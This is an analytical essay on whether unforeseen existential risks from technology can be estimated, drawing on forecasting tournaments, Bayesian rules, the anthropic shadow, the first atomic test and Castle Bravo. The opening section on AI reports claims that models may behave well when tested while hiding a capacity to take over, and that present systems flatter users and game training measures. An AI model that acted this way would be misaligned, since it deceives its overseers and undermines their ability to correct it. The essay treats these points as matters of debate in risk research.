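Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, raised this sort of objection to a danger that people have described in some detail. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in the question. They were responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained by methods like today's will develop preferences alien to human ones and, once it is powerful enough, kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues asked for a theory with testable predictions about weaker systems, which would not require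 a murderous superintelligence to exist first, and thought that the book offered none.

Barnett and colleagues compared the argument to suspecting that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot is possible, but implausible without specific evidence. They also denied that people would get only one try at making AI safe. Engineers made cars and planes safer by building successive versions and fixing what went wrong, and Barnett and colleagues thought that language models had become much more controllable in the same way. They expected a long middle stage in which AI, like Microsoft, could resist control in some circumstances but could not take over the world.

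In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, S.K. objected that no AI model then known could take over or survive without people. An AI that knew this would have little reason to try to take over, so good behaviour so far is weak evidence about more capable systems. S.K. added that models can probably tell when someone is testing them. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the relevant behaviour might not appear until systems were very capable, and that a logical argument for a danger is still evidence.

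These replies are persuasive up to a point. A danger that exists only above some level of ability can't be observed below that level, just as the inhabitants of Nielsen's imaginary planet had never seen a fire. But this also means that observation below that level can't distinguish a sound warning from a false one, so the warning has to be judged by its argument alone. The testability objection is therefore stronger against the fear of an unforeseen danger than against Yudkowsky and Soares, its original target, because they at least describe a mechanism that critics can examine.

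The best answer is to predict a class of surprises instead of a particular one. Nobody in 1930 could have described the damage that refrigerant gases would do to the ozone layer, but somebody could have predicted that some widely used chemical would cause serious harm that its makers had not expected. That prediction could have turned out to be wrong, but it came true. Researchers can count how often new products have caused unexpected harm and revise the figure if such cases stop.

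This record has the same gap as Deutsch's evidence from history, because it includes only surprises that people survived. Frequent surprises in the past are good evidence that more are coming, but anyone who fears extinction also has to argue that the worst could be thousands of times worse than any so far.

### Who has to justify the probability

An untestable danger may still deserve attention if the loss would be large enough. Many people who work on existential risk multiply a small probability by an enormous loss, and tell critics that the probability only has to be more than negligible. The philosopher David Thorstad called this the "nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. He quoted a blogger who gave a 0.01 per cent chance to the claim that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people. That makes 10⁴⁸ people in expectation,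 so reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ would be worth 10²⁸ lives.

Thorstad objected that the blogger had supplied a number instead of an argument, a "naming game" that anyone can play. As an example, he invented a "time of carols" hypothesis, on which everyone in the future will be tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and gave it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He argued that countless claims about the distant future contradict one another, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. Anyone who gives a particular claim a 1 per cent chance therefore has to argue for it.

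He added that the gambit weakens each time it is repeated. If a conclusion depends on several doubtful claims, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is one in a million for three claims and one in 10¹⁶ for eight. The second figure is below every cut-off he listed from writers who would ignore very small probabilities, the lowest of which was 5 in 10¹⁶.

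A further problem is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger demands money and threatens some fantastic harm if he doesn't get it. However low a probability the victim gives the threat, the stranger can name a harm big enough to outweigh it, and a person who always multiplies probability by harm will pay. Hájek and Jackson discuss this problem alongside Pascal's wager and the difficulties that extremely low and undefined probabilities cause. Arguments about unforeseen dangers seem especially open to this abuse, because nobody can point to a mechanism that would limit the harm. Price's low evidential bar is open to it too if only the size of the loss matters, and the maximin rule ignores probability.

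The philosopher Richard Chappell, whom Thorstad had also quoted, replied that he had been explaining how a hypothesis can be probably false and still matter a great deal, which is why people insure their homes against fire. He said he had not been arguing for any particular probability. He also objected that Thorstad was treating his own starting assumptions as the default and asking only his opponents to justify theirs. Thorstad answered that his academic readers already understood how uncertainty works, and that the useful debate was about the evidence for specific claims. Chappell seems right that an unlikely danger can still matter, and Thorstad seems right that calling its probability "non-negligible" doesn't show that it is.

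Unforeseen danger is also a much broader hypothesis than endless carols, since it covers every catastrophe that nobody has thought of. Many tiny probabilities can add up to a substantial one. For example, a million mutually exclusive scenarios with a chance of 1 in 100 million each have a combined chance of 1 per cent. If the total is anywhere near that, acting on it would be ordinary prudence and not a mugging. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill pointed out that cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. Whether anyone can estimate the total is a separate problem, which formal work on unawareness addresses.

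Thorstad's demand is harder to meet when someone uses the total risk from unknown dangers to defend a particular policy. Even if those dangers together had a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, banning one technology would reduce that chance only if the technology were more dangerous than whatever people did instead. Showing this requires an argument about the technology itself, such as the one about self-spreading microbes.

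### Policies that sceptics could accept

The sceptics' arguments are compatible with a good deal of safety policy. Barnett and colleagues supported testing products in the real world and correcting faults as they appear, and they took seriously the risks that AI systems already exhibit, such as flattering users and gaming the measures used in training. Hansson proposed that people search for possibilities that point in different directions, have scientists investigate them, and choose a course they could still defend in retrospect. Thorstad asked for better direct arguments, which gives researchers a reason to look for specific mechanisms.

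Sceptics can also support general protection, such as cleaner indoor air and emergency foods, when known threats justify the cost. Their arguments rule out expensive measures whose only justification is an undescribed danger, such as a worldwide surveillance system built for an unnamed black ball or a ban on a technology merely because something might go wrong. A permanently occupied refuge is a borderline case. A sceptic would pay for one only if nuclear war, engineered disease and other dangers that people can already describe made it worth the money.

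## Whether such a danger can be given a probability

Thorstad's demand that people argue for their probabilities is hard to meet for unforeseen dangers, and few have tried. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* reports that Thomas Rowe and Simon Beard's 2018 survey of existential risk estimates found only one source with a figure for unknown risks. Deutsch rejects all such estimates, but a government deciding how much to spend on refuges or emergency foods would still like to know whether the chance is closer to one in ten or one in a million.

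### Two published guesses

The source Rowe and Beard found was *Global Challenges* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), a catalogue of twelve risks to civilisation. Pamlin and Armstrong gave "unknown consequences" a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity or causing a permanent collapse within a hundred years, and a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that might eventually lead to such an outcome. The 0.1 per cent is ten times their figure for synthetic biology or nanotechnology. Only AI, at 0 to 10 per cent, might be more dangerous.

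Pamlin and Armstrong wrote that no actual data exist and that the numbers are "best guesses by experts". They reasoned that unexpected events have happened repeatedly, and that faster technological change and greater international tension would probably make future ones worse. Their category covers unforeseen dangers and also far-fetched ones that somebody has already described, such as a pollutant that makes everyone sterile or computer games so addictive that people die rather than stop playing. Each of these seems very unlikely, but the chance that at least one happens could be significant.

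Pamlin and Armstrong also mentioned ways to estimate the total risk without listing its causes, but called them very speculative. One uses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the galaxy seems to contain no other civilisations although there has been plenty of time for them to appear. If the explanation is that civilisations usually destroy themselves, the total risk to humanity is high, and some of it may come from causes nobody has thought of. The paradox has many other possible explanations, however. Leslie's doomsday argument also estimates the total risk without listing its causes.

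Toby Ord's estimate is much higher. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-caused risks at 1 in 30 over the next hundred years. That is the same as his figure for engineered pandemics and about 33 times his figure for nuclear war. It makes up a fifth of his total for all risks, which is 1 in 6. He gave a separate combined figure of 1 in 50 for other dangers such as nanotechnology and permanent dystopia.

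Ord explained the number in *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He did not put it much lower because of his thought experiment about the scientists of 1930, who would have missed most of today's dangers. He was less sure why it should not be higher. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggested as a reason that a century is a short time, and Ord agreed. He also thought there was a decent chance that people would start managing all kinds of risk better before the century ended.

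These are sensible considerations, but they hardly narrow the number down. They would fit 1 in 10 or 1 in 300 almost as well.

Koehler raised a more general problem with Ord's claim that uncertainty about a danger is usually a reason to worry more. If so, she replied, people should worry most about whatever they have not thought of yet, and nothing would limit their concern. Ord accepted that some positive argument for concern is necessary. He would worry much less about AI, for example, without the analogy with human intelligence, which gave people their power over other species. He has no comparable argument for unforeseen dangers, only the observation that earlier lists of dangers would have been incomplete.

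Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 1 to 10 per cent for unforeseen dangers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls this range surprisingly precise for such a subject. Pamlin and Armstrong's figure supports that view, since it is about a tenth of the bottom of his range. Ord's definition of catastrophe is somewhat wider than theirs, but that is unlikely to explain the 33-fold difference between his central estimate and their figure.

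Ord returned to his estimates in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), a talk about climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. He said that none of his estimates for those four risks had changed very much, and he gave no new figure for unforeseen dangers.

### Subtracting the known causes

Another method is to ask people for the total risk and for the risk from each known cause, and then subtract the known risks from the total. The Forecasting Research Institute collected such estimates in 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions about the near future. They discussed the questions in teams and tried to persuade one another. The table shows the superforecasters' median answers for the period up to 2100, as reported by Hadshar and the Institute. The sums and differences were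 calculated for this report.

| Cause | More than 10% of people die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people survive |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural and engineered pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of these causes | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total risk, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |
| Difference | 1.07% | 0.53% |

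The superforecasters' medians for the causes in the table add up to less than half their median for extinction from all causes. The difference does not measure the risk they assigned to other causes, because the medians for individual causes need not add up to the median for the total. Suppose three forecasters all assign zero risk to causes other than AI and nuclear war. One gives AI a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction and nuclear war none, the second gives nuclear war 1 per cent and AI none, and the third gives both zero. The median is zero for AI and zero for nuclear war, but the median total is 1 per cent, so subtraction would wrongly attribute a 1 per cent risk to other causes.

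The forecasts for 2050 suggest that something like this happened. The superforecasters' median forecast for the total risk of extinction by then was 0.3 per cent, of which AI, nuclear weapons and other natural causes made up about 0.04 percentage points. Even with a generous allowance for pathogens, unlisted causes would have to account for more than four-fifths of the total, which the superforecasters probably did not mean.

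Some of the difference may also come from foreseen dangers that are not in the table, such as nanotechnology. The organisers also collected the pathogen figures in a separate survey after the tournament, and not everyone answered it. Analysts could get a more meaningful figure by subtracting each person's answers from their own total before taking a median. Even then, they would have to ask directly about unforeseen dangers to separate them from known ones that the organisers left out.

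The experts' answers are even harder to use. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and that the median AI expert put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3 per cent. The first figure covers experts in every field and the second only those in AI, so the difference between them means very little.

Later work on the tournament has tested the forecasters but not the remainder. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that neither side materially changed its views during four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall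 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Short-term accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer the group that estimated 1 per cent to the group that estimated 6 per cent.

Such forecasts also can't be reliably checked against data. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that analysts can study the trend in deaths from terrorism, but that a similar analysis of deaths from AI would describe present systems, not the future ones that worry people. With an unforeseen danger, nobody knows which deaths to count. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not rely on forecasts of extinction from AI, and there is even less reason to rely on forecasts for a technology that nobody has identified.

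### Whether newer dangers are larger

In *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, Michael Dickens infers from Ord's estimates that the more recently people discovered a risk, the larger it tends to be. Ord rates natural hazards lowest, with asteroids and comets at 1 in a million. His estimates are higher for dangers that arose in the twentieth century, with nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and highest for those that future technology may make possible, with engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and AI at 1 in 10. If the pattern continues, the worst dangers may be ones that nobody has discovered yet.

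He found this argument compelling but was no more than 50 per cent confident in it. IEET's *We May be Systematically Underestimating the Probability of Annihilation* had argued similarly that the unintended effects of technology should become more devastating as it becomes more powerful.

Dickens also considered a possible rival explanation, that all these dangers are unlikely and the newer ones look larger only because people understand them less. Ord described how this could happen. An asteroid impact seems a very plausible way for humanity to end until one considers that people have survived for about 2,000 centuries without being wiped out by one. New technologies have no such record to bring the estimates down. If people started by giving every danger a 1 in 10 chance and lowered the figure as evidence came in, the oldest dangers would end up with the lowest figures even if all the dangers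 were equally harmless.

Errors in these estimates matter more when dangers are ranked, because the ranking favours overestimates. Suppose ten dangers each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and an analyst is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each one by a factor of ten. The dangers at the top of the list will almost certainly be ones overestimated at 1 in 100. The least understood dangers allow the largest errors, so they are the most likely to reach the top.

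Dickens replied that a long safe history is a poor guide to future risk because today's technology and worldwide connections have no precedent. He added that some catastrophes have clearly come close to happening, since the United States and the Soviet Union almost started a nuclear war more than once.

Past changes in the estimates don't consistently support either explanation. Climate scientists used to think that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would likely warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. They have since narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C, which makes extreme warming less likely and is one reason Ord thinks the existential risk from climate change has fallen. That fits the rival explanation, but better understanding of nuclear winter made that danger look worse. Ord also told Wiblin and colleagues that he had expected to show fairly clearly that climate change posed little existential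 risk, and had found this harder than he thought.

Another weakness of Dickens's pattern is that a danger may be much older than its discovery. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and they proposed in 1980 that one had killed the dinosaurs. People therefore learned about this danger long after they had nuclear weapons, yet Ord ranks it among the smallest. How long a danger has existed seems to be what matters. An undiscovered natural hazard is probably small, because people have survived exposure to it all along. The pattern therefore gives a reason to worry about undiscovered dangers only if they come from new technology.

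Whether newer technologies appear more dangerous also depends on whose estimates one uses. The superforecasters agreed with Ord that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, and nuclear weapons more likely than natural hazards. But they put the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01 per cent, below the 0.074 per cent for nuclear weapons, although genetic engineering is the newer technology. Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics is more than 300 times their extinction figure. Estimates that differ this much may support a suspicion that worse dangers are coming, but they can't establish the size of the increase.

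Dickens gave two further reasons why unknown risks might matter less than the trend implies. The first is AI. It is hard to see a greater danger than machines taking control of the future from people, and friendly machines might remove most of the other dangers. He found this the most persuasive objection. The second is that people will probably work harder to reduce risks of every kind before the unknown technologies arrive. This may be true, but it is a poor reason to neglect unknown risks today, since that work may be what reduces them.

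### A thousand harmless inventions

Probability theory offers a more formal way to learn from the past. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession to estimate the chance of something that has never yet happened. Suppose that each invention has the same unknown chance *p* of killing everyone. Before looking at the record, someone treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The chance that *n* inventions in a row are harmless is then the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all those values:

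∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

The chance that all the inventions are harmless is 1/1,001 for 1,000 inventions and 1/1,002 for 1,001. After 1,000 harmless inventions, the chance that the next is also harmless is therefore (1/1,002) ÷ (1/1,001), or 1,001/1,002. The chance that it is fatal is 1/1,002, or about 0.1 per cent.

The same calculation gives a much higher risk for the next thousand inventions taken together. The chance that all of them are harmless is (1/2,001) ÷ (1/1,001), or 1,001/2,001, so the chance that at least one is fatal is 1,000/2,001, just under half. This is lower than the 63 per cent for gambles with a fixed 1-in-1,000 risk, because each harmless invention lowers the estimate for those that follow.

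The answer of one half depends very little on the record. After only 10 harmless inventions, the chance that at least one of the next 10 is fatal is 10/21, or 48 per cent, and after a million harmless inventions the chance for the next million is about one half. The uniform prior gives a chance of about one half whenever the number of inventions doubles. It also implies that the first invention had an even chance of killing everyone, which is absurd if that invention was a stone axe.

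A more sensible starting point does not settle the matter. Imagine two people who both think that the first invention has a 1 in 100 chance of being fatal:

- The first is practically certain that *p* is greater than one in a million, and thinks it is probably no more than a few per cent. After 1,000 harmless inventions, she gives a 48 per cent chance that at least one of the next 1,000 will be fatal.
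- The second thinks there is an 87 per cent chance that *p* is below one in a million, and a small chance that it is large. The safe record almost rules out the large values, so he gives a chance of only 0.7 per cent.

In statisticians' notation, their priors are Beta(1, 99) and Beta(1/99, 1). They agreed on the risk from the first invention and have seen the same record, yet one's answer is almost 70 times the other's.

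A worse problem is that the rule treats all inventions as draws from a single source, so that each harmless one is evidence about the next. But a thousand years of zips, bicycles and antibiotics would provide very little evidence about an artificial organism that reproduces in the wild. Perhaps only 10 of the 1,000 inventions could ever have harmed the whole world. Counting only those 10, the rule gives the next invention of that kind a 1 in 12 chance of being fatal. Narrower categories have shorter records, and a technology unlike any before it has no record at all. The rule then gives a probability of one half, which comes entirely from the prior.

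Some of the 1,000 inventions might not be harmless, because the record shows only that they have not caused a catastrophe yet. An engineer listing harmless inventions in 1950 would have included the refrigerant gases that were already damaging the ozone layer.

The rule works better for natural hazards, which have changed much less over time. After 2,000 centuries of survival, it gives a 1 in 2,002 chance of extinction in the next century. Ord drew a similar limit, about 1 in 2,000, from the same record. If the risk had been 1 per cent a century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would have been 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion.

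### Only survivors can inspect the record

Even a long record may mislead if nobody would have survived to see a different outcome. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued that people who study past catastrophes will tend to underestimate how often the most destructive kinds occur, because planets where they happened are less likely to have anyone left to study them.

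Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 10 per cent chance of suffering a certain kind of disaster, which kills everyone nine times out of ten. About 100 planets are struck, and observers survive on 10 of them. Another 900 planets escape. Of the 910 planets with observers, only 10 bear the scars, so a survivor who looked at how often such disasters had happened would estimate a chance of 1.1 per cent instead of 10. In general, if a disaster happens with probability *P* and kills everyone with probability *Q*, the proportion of surviving planets with scars is

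*P*(1 − *Q*) / (1 − *PQ*)

As *Q* approaches 1, this falls to zero whatever the value of *P*. If the disaster always kills everyone, no planet with survivors has one in its past, however common such disasters are. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that estimates of such disasters based on the historical record deserve no confidence.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejected this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He agreed that nobody can find in their own past a disaster that killed everyone, but denied that this biases estimates the way studying only successful companies would bias an estimate of how often companies fail.

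A variation on the planets illustrates the disagreement. Suppose the disaster always kills everyone, and that people do not know whether its chance is 90 per cent (the dangerous case) or 10 per cent (the safe case). Of the 1,000 planets, 100 survive in the dangerous case and 900 in the safe case. Every survivor sees a clean record in both cases, but being alive is itself evidence, because survival was nine times as likely in the safe case. If the survivors first thought the two cases equally likely, they should now give the safe case a 90 per cent chance, with no further correction for disasters they could not have seen.

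Whether this works depends on whether people can treat their own existence as evidence. One objection is that they were bound to find themselves alive, since otherwise they could not have asked the question. Leslie answered this objection in another context with the example of a prisoner who survives because fifty marksmen fire at him and all miss. The prisoner could not wonder about his survival if he had died, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, survival is evidence that the past was fairly safe, so Thomas seems to have the stronger argument.

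However, his conclusion is only slightly reassuring about unforeseen technological dangers. It allows people to take the record at face value, but the record is still short, and future inventions may not resemble past ones. If the shadow were real, the safe record would be even weaker evidence of future safety.

### Leaving room for something else

Even if a probability can't be drawn from the record, it is a mistake to give unforeseen dangers no chance at all. Probabilities for a complete set of possibilities have to add up to 100 per cent, so if the list of dangers may be incomplete, some of that total has to go to a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on the list". Bostrom included a catch-all in each of his classes of existential risk, and Ord's 1 in 30 and Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1 per cent are estimates of its probability.

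Under Bayes' rule, the usual rule for learning from evidence, a hypothesis with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever happens. Someone who gave zero probability to the catch-all for unlisted dangers could therefore see one such disaster after another and never conclude that the list was incomplete.

But to learn from evidence, people have to judge how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. They can do this for an asteroid impact, because they know what asteroids do, but the philosopher Wesley Salmon thought it was hopeless for a catch-all, because it would require knowing what science will discover. For example, eighty years without a catastrophe would count strongly against an unknown danger that strikes soon after an invention, but hardly at all against one that builds up for centuries.

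Astronomers have solved a simpler version of the problem. By Ord's account, they think they have found about 95 per cent of the roughly 920 asteroids between one and ten kilometres across near the Earth's orbit. They use the rate at which new asteroids turn up to estimate how many remain undiscovered. If they keep finding the same ones, few can be left. Ord suggested that somebody could plot the discovery of existential risks over time in the same way, but he saw no particular sign that people were running out of new risks to find.

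Such a graph would be worth having, but it could not show how many dangers from inventions remain undiscovered, as it does for asteroids. The number of large asteroids hardly changes while astronomers search, whereas new technologies keep adding possible dangers. The dates at which people noticed dangers also depend on how many people were looking, and very few looked for existential risks before the 1940s. Even a correct count of undiscovered dangers would not give their probability, since a hundred of them could together be less likely to cause a catastrophe than a single other danger.

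### When the list grows

Decision theorists call people "unaware" of a possibility if they have not conceived of it. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for changing one's beliefs, which they called reverse Bayesianism. Under this rule, people who discover a new possibility should give it some probability without changing the relative probabilities of the possibilities they already knew about.

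Suppose a forecaster in 1930 gives war a 2 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, disease a 1 per cent chance, and survival the remaining 97 per cent. She then learns about nuclear weapons and gives them a 2 per cent chance. To keep the total at 100 per cent, she reduces each of her earlier figures by a fiftieth, to 1.96, 0.98 and 95.06 per cent. War is still twice as likely as disease to destroy civilisation, because she learned nothing that should change their relative likelihood.

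If she had already set aside 3 per cent for something not on her list, she could take the 2 per cent for nuclear weapons from that and leave her probabilities for war and disease unchanged. But how much should then remain in the catch-all is not obvious. She might leave it at 1 per cent, since one of the unknown dangers is now known, or raise it to 5 per cent, since the surprise showed that her list was less complete than she had supposed. The rule allows either response, because both preserve the ratio of war to disease.

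The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, whose *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) introduces limited awareness, doubt that even the ratios should always stay fixed. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair and are not merely friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for him, which had not occurred to him. The new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to friendship, although he had already considered both.

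The same can happen with technology. Refrigerant gases had passed the usual tests because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. A regulator who learned in the 1970s that they could damage the ozone layer had reason to add a new danger to the list, but also to trust those tests less, and so to think other chemicals that had passed them more dangerous compared with, say, war. Reverse Bayesianism is therefore reasonable when a discovery has no bearing on the older possibilities, but discoveries about technology often do.

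Steele and Stefánsson also address the puzzle of how people seem to learn in which situations surprises are likely, even though they cannot control what they are unaware of and each new possibility surprises them. A chemist has good reason to expect more surprises from an entirely new class of compounds than from table salt, so she can give the catch-all a larger share of the probability when she works with the new compounds, without describing anything it contains.

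This is probably the most useful result for policy. A government choosing between two technologies often needs to know only which is more likely to have an unforeseen danger, and it may be able to judge that without a probability for either. Such comparisons support the earlier argument that a self-spreading microbe carries more unknown danger in the wild than in a laboratory. They are less useful for deciding how much to spend on protection, because that depends on the absolute size of the risk.

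None of these theories supplies that size. They describe how beliefs should fit together and change, but they need an initial probability. One person could start with Ord's 1 in 30 and another with Pamlin and Armstrong's 1 in 1,000, and both could follow every rule correctly. Evidence would bring their estimates together only if they agreed beforehand on what an unforeseen danger would look like, such as how often smaller surprises should occur and how much warning they should give.

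## Whether past dangers could have been seen in advance

Few of the best-known dangers from past technologies were complete surprises. Usually somebody had imagined the danger, or had the facts needed to work it out, well before most experts accepted it. Studying who suspected each danger, when they did, and what would have exposed it sooner gives some evidence about how people miss dangers.

### The atmosphere and the first atomic bomb

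Three years before the first atomic test, physicists worried that a bomb might set the air on fire. Edward Teller raised the possibility at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942 (Wiescher and Langanke, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, 2024). Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If the bomb made enough of them fuse, the energy might heat the surrounding air until it fused too, spreading the reaction around the world.

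Robert Oppenheimer travelled to discuss with the physicist Arthur Compton whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They agreed that they needed experiments to confirm that it would not. Nobody did those experiments before the first atomic test in July 1945. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, had estimated that the explosion would not be hot or dense enough to ignite the atmosphere, but he had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

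The argument for safety is that fusion in air would release energy more slowly than the hot gas loses it, so a nuclear fire could not spread. Very hot air gives off X-rays, which carry energy away through the cooler, transparent air around it. In a secret report of 1946, Teller and two colleagues calculated that the losses exceed the gains at every temperature. They guessed how readily the nuclei fuse from the size of the nuclei, and this guess later proved too pessimistic.

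Bethe (1946) made a similar case to the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The air around a bomb reaches about a million degrees, whereas the centre of the sun reaches about 20 million, and even there the reactions take millions of years. He also answered the charge that physicists were stretching their theories too far. He agreed that they should be cautious about energies higher than any they had studied, where new phenomena would certainly appear, but the energies in question were lower than those in ordinary laboratory work. Whether a technology stays within the range that people have studied is a helpful test in other cases too, since many of the technologies that worry people go beyond it.

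Experimenters made the measurements in the early 1950s, using an accelerator built for the purpose at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the results mattered. They found that nitrogen nuclei fuse even less readily than Teller had assumed.

In the 1946 analysis, a group of outstanding physicists looked hard at what a bomb might do to nitrogen. They were right that the air would not burn, but they overlooked the production of radioactive carbon. According to Wiescher and Langanke, neutrons from the explosions turned some of the nitrogen into this carbon, and by the 1960s tests had doubled its proportion in the atmosphere.

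Nobody knows what risk the people who built the atomic bomb thought they were taking. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) describes an interview in which Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent, a physicist, could find no basis for such a number in the 1946 report. He asked Bethe about it in 2000, and Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. If Compton did mean three in a million as a threshold, he was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of about 2.3 billion people.

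### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Fallout reached several inhabited islands within hours. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, and a Japanese fisherman died.

The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked lithium-7. The fuel contained both lithium-6 and lithium-7, but the designers supposedly expected only lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Lithium-7 also produces tritium when fast neutrons hit it, and this is said to have doubled the yield. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the story as an example of scientists who understood the theory but applied it too narrowly.

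In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, Bates and Chadwick (2024) call this explanation false. They work at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. They accept that the explanation has some basis, since the first paper to report tritium from this reaction appeared on the day of the test, and estimates of how often the reaction happens rose more than sixfold by July. But when their laboratory simulated the explosion with modern computer codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. Scientists at the rival Livermore laboratory got similar results with their own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged how the bomb's materials would behave under extreme conditions, but say nobody may ever fully know the real reason.

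For decades, experts repeated a mistaken explanation of what went wrong in this case, in both internal Los Alamos documents and popular histories. People who learn from past surprises usually assume that somebody has at least found the correct explanation.

The yield was also less of a surprise than most accounts suggest. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, cite a telegram sent 11 days before the test, in which the designers gave a maximum possible yield of about 15 megatons. They did not expect a yield that high but wanted the safety planners to allow for it. The planners' policy was to protect people against the maximum possible yield, and equipment only against the most probable one. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already ordered aircraft to stay far enough away to be safe from an even larger explosion.

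This policy may have saved the aircrews, but it didn't protect the islanders, because the forecasters gave too little weight to fallout from radioactive material that the explosion would carry into the stratosphere. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the fallout would have reached the islands even at the predicted yield, since a 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud of similar size. They had some reason to be kind to the planners, since one worked at Los Alamos and the other at a defence agency, but their conclusion is unflattering because it means that a test that went exactly to plan would still have harmed people.

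The planners also knew how to reduce the fallout. They carried out four of the six tests in the series on barges, partly to keep heavy particles of coral out of the cloud. They set Bravo off on a reef because its measuring instruments needed solid ground. They therefore knew of the danger to the islands but wrongly judged it to be small.

### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Bravo's planners allowed for an error in one part of their reasoning and made an error in another. Ord and colleagues offer a formula for this problem. When an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result is only the probability *if the expert's argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean "the safety argument is sound". The probability that people actually face is then

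P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|¬A) is its probability if the argument is unsound. Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion, that one such argument in a thousand is unsound, and that the risk would then be one in a thousand:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

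One flawed argument in a thousand is a modest assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get 1 or 2 per cent of drug doses wrong.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory may be inadequate, the model may apply the theory badly, or somebody may make a mistake in the calculation. The argument is sound only if it passes all three tests, so if T, M and C stand for passing them,

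P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

If the three parts of the argument have a 99.9, 99 and 99.9 per cent chance of being sound, the whole argument has a 1.2 per cent chance of containing a flaw. Checking can catch many calculation errors, such as the mix-up between metric and imperial units that caused NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999. Failures of theory are much harder to catch. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, which was too low by a factor of more than a hundred. Checking his sums would not have exposed the error, because he did not know that radioactivity produces heat inside the planet.

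Doubt about an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion should raise the estimate, because the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower. For an estimate of 10 per cent, the adjustment makes hardly any difference.

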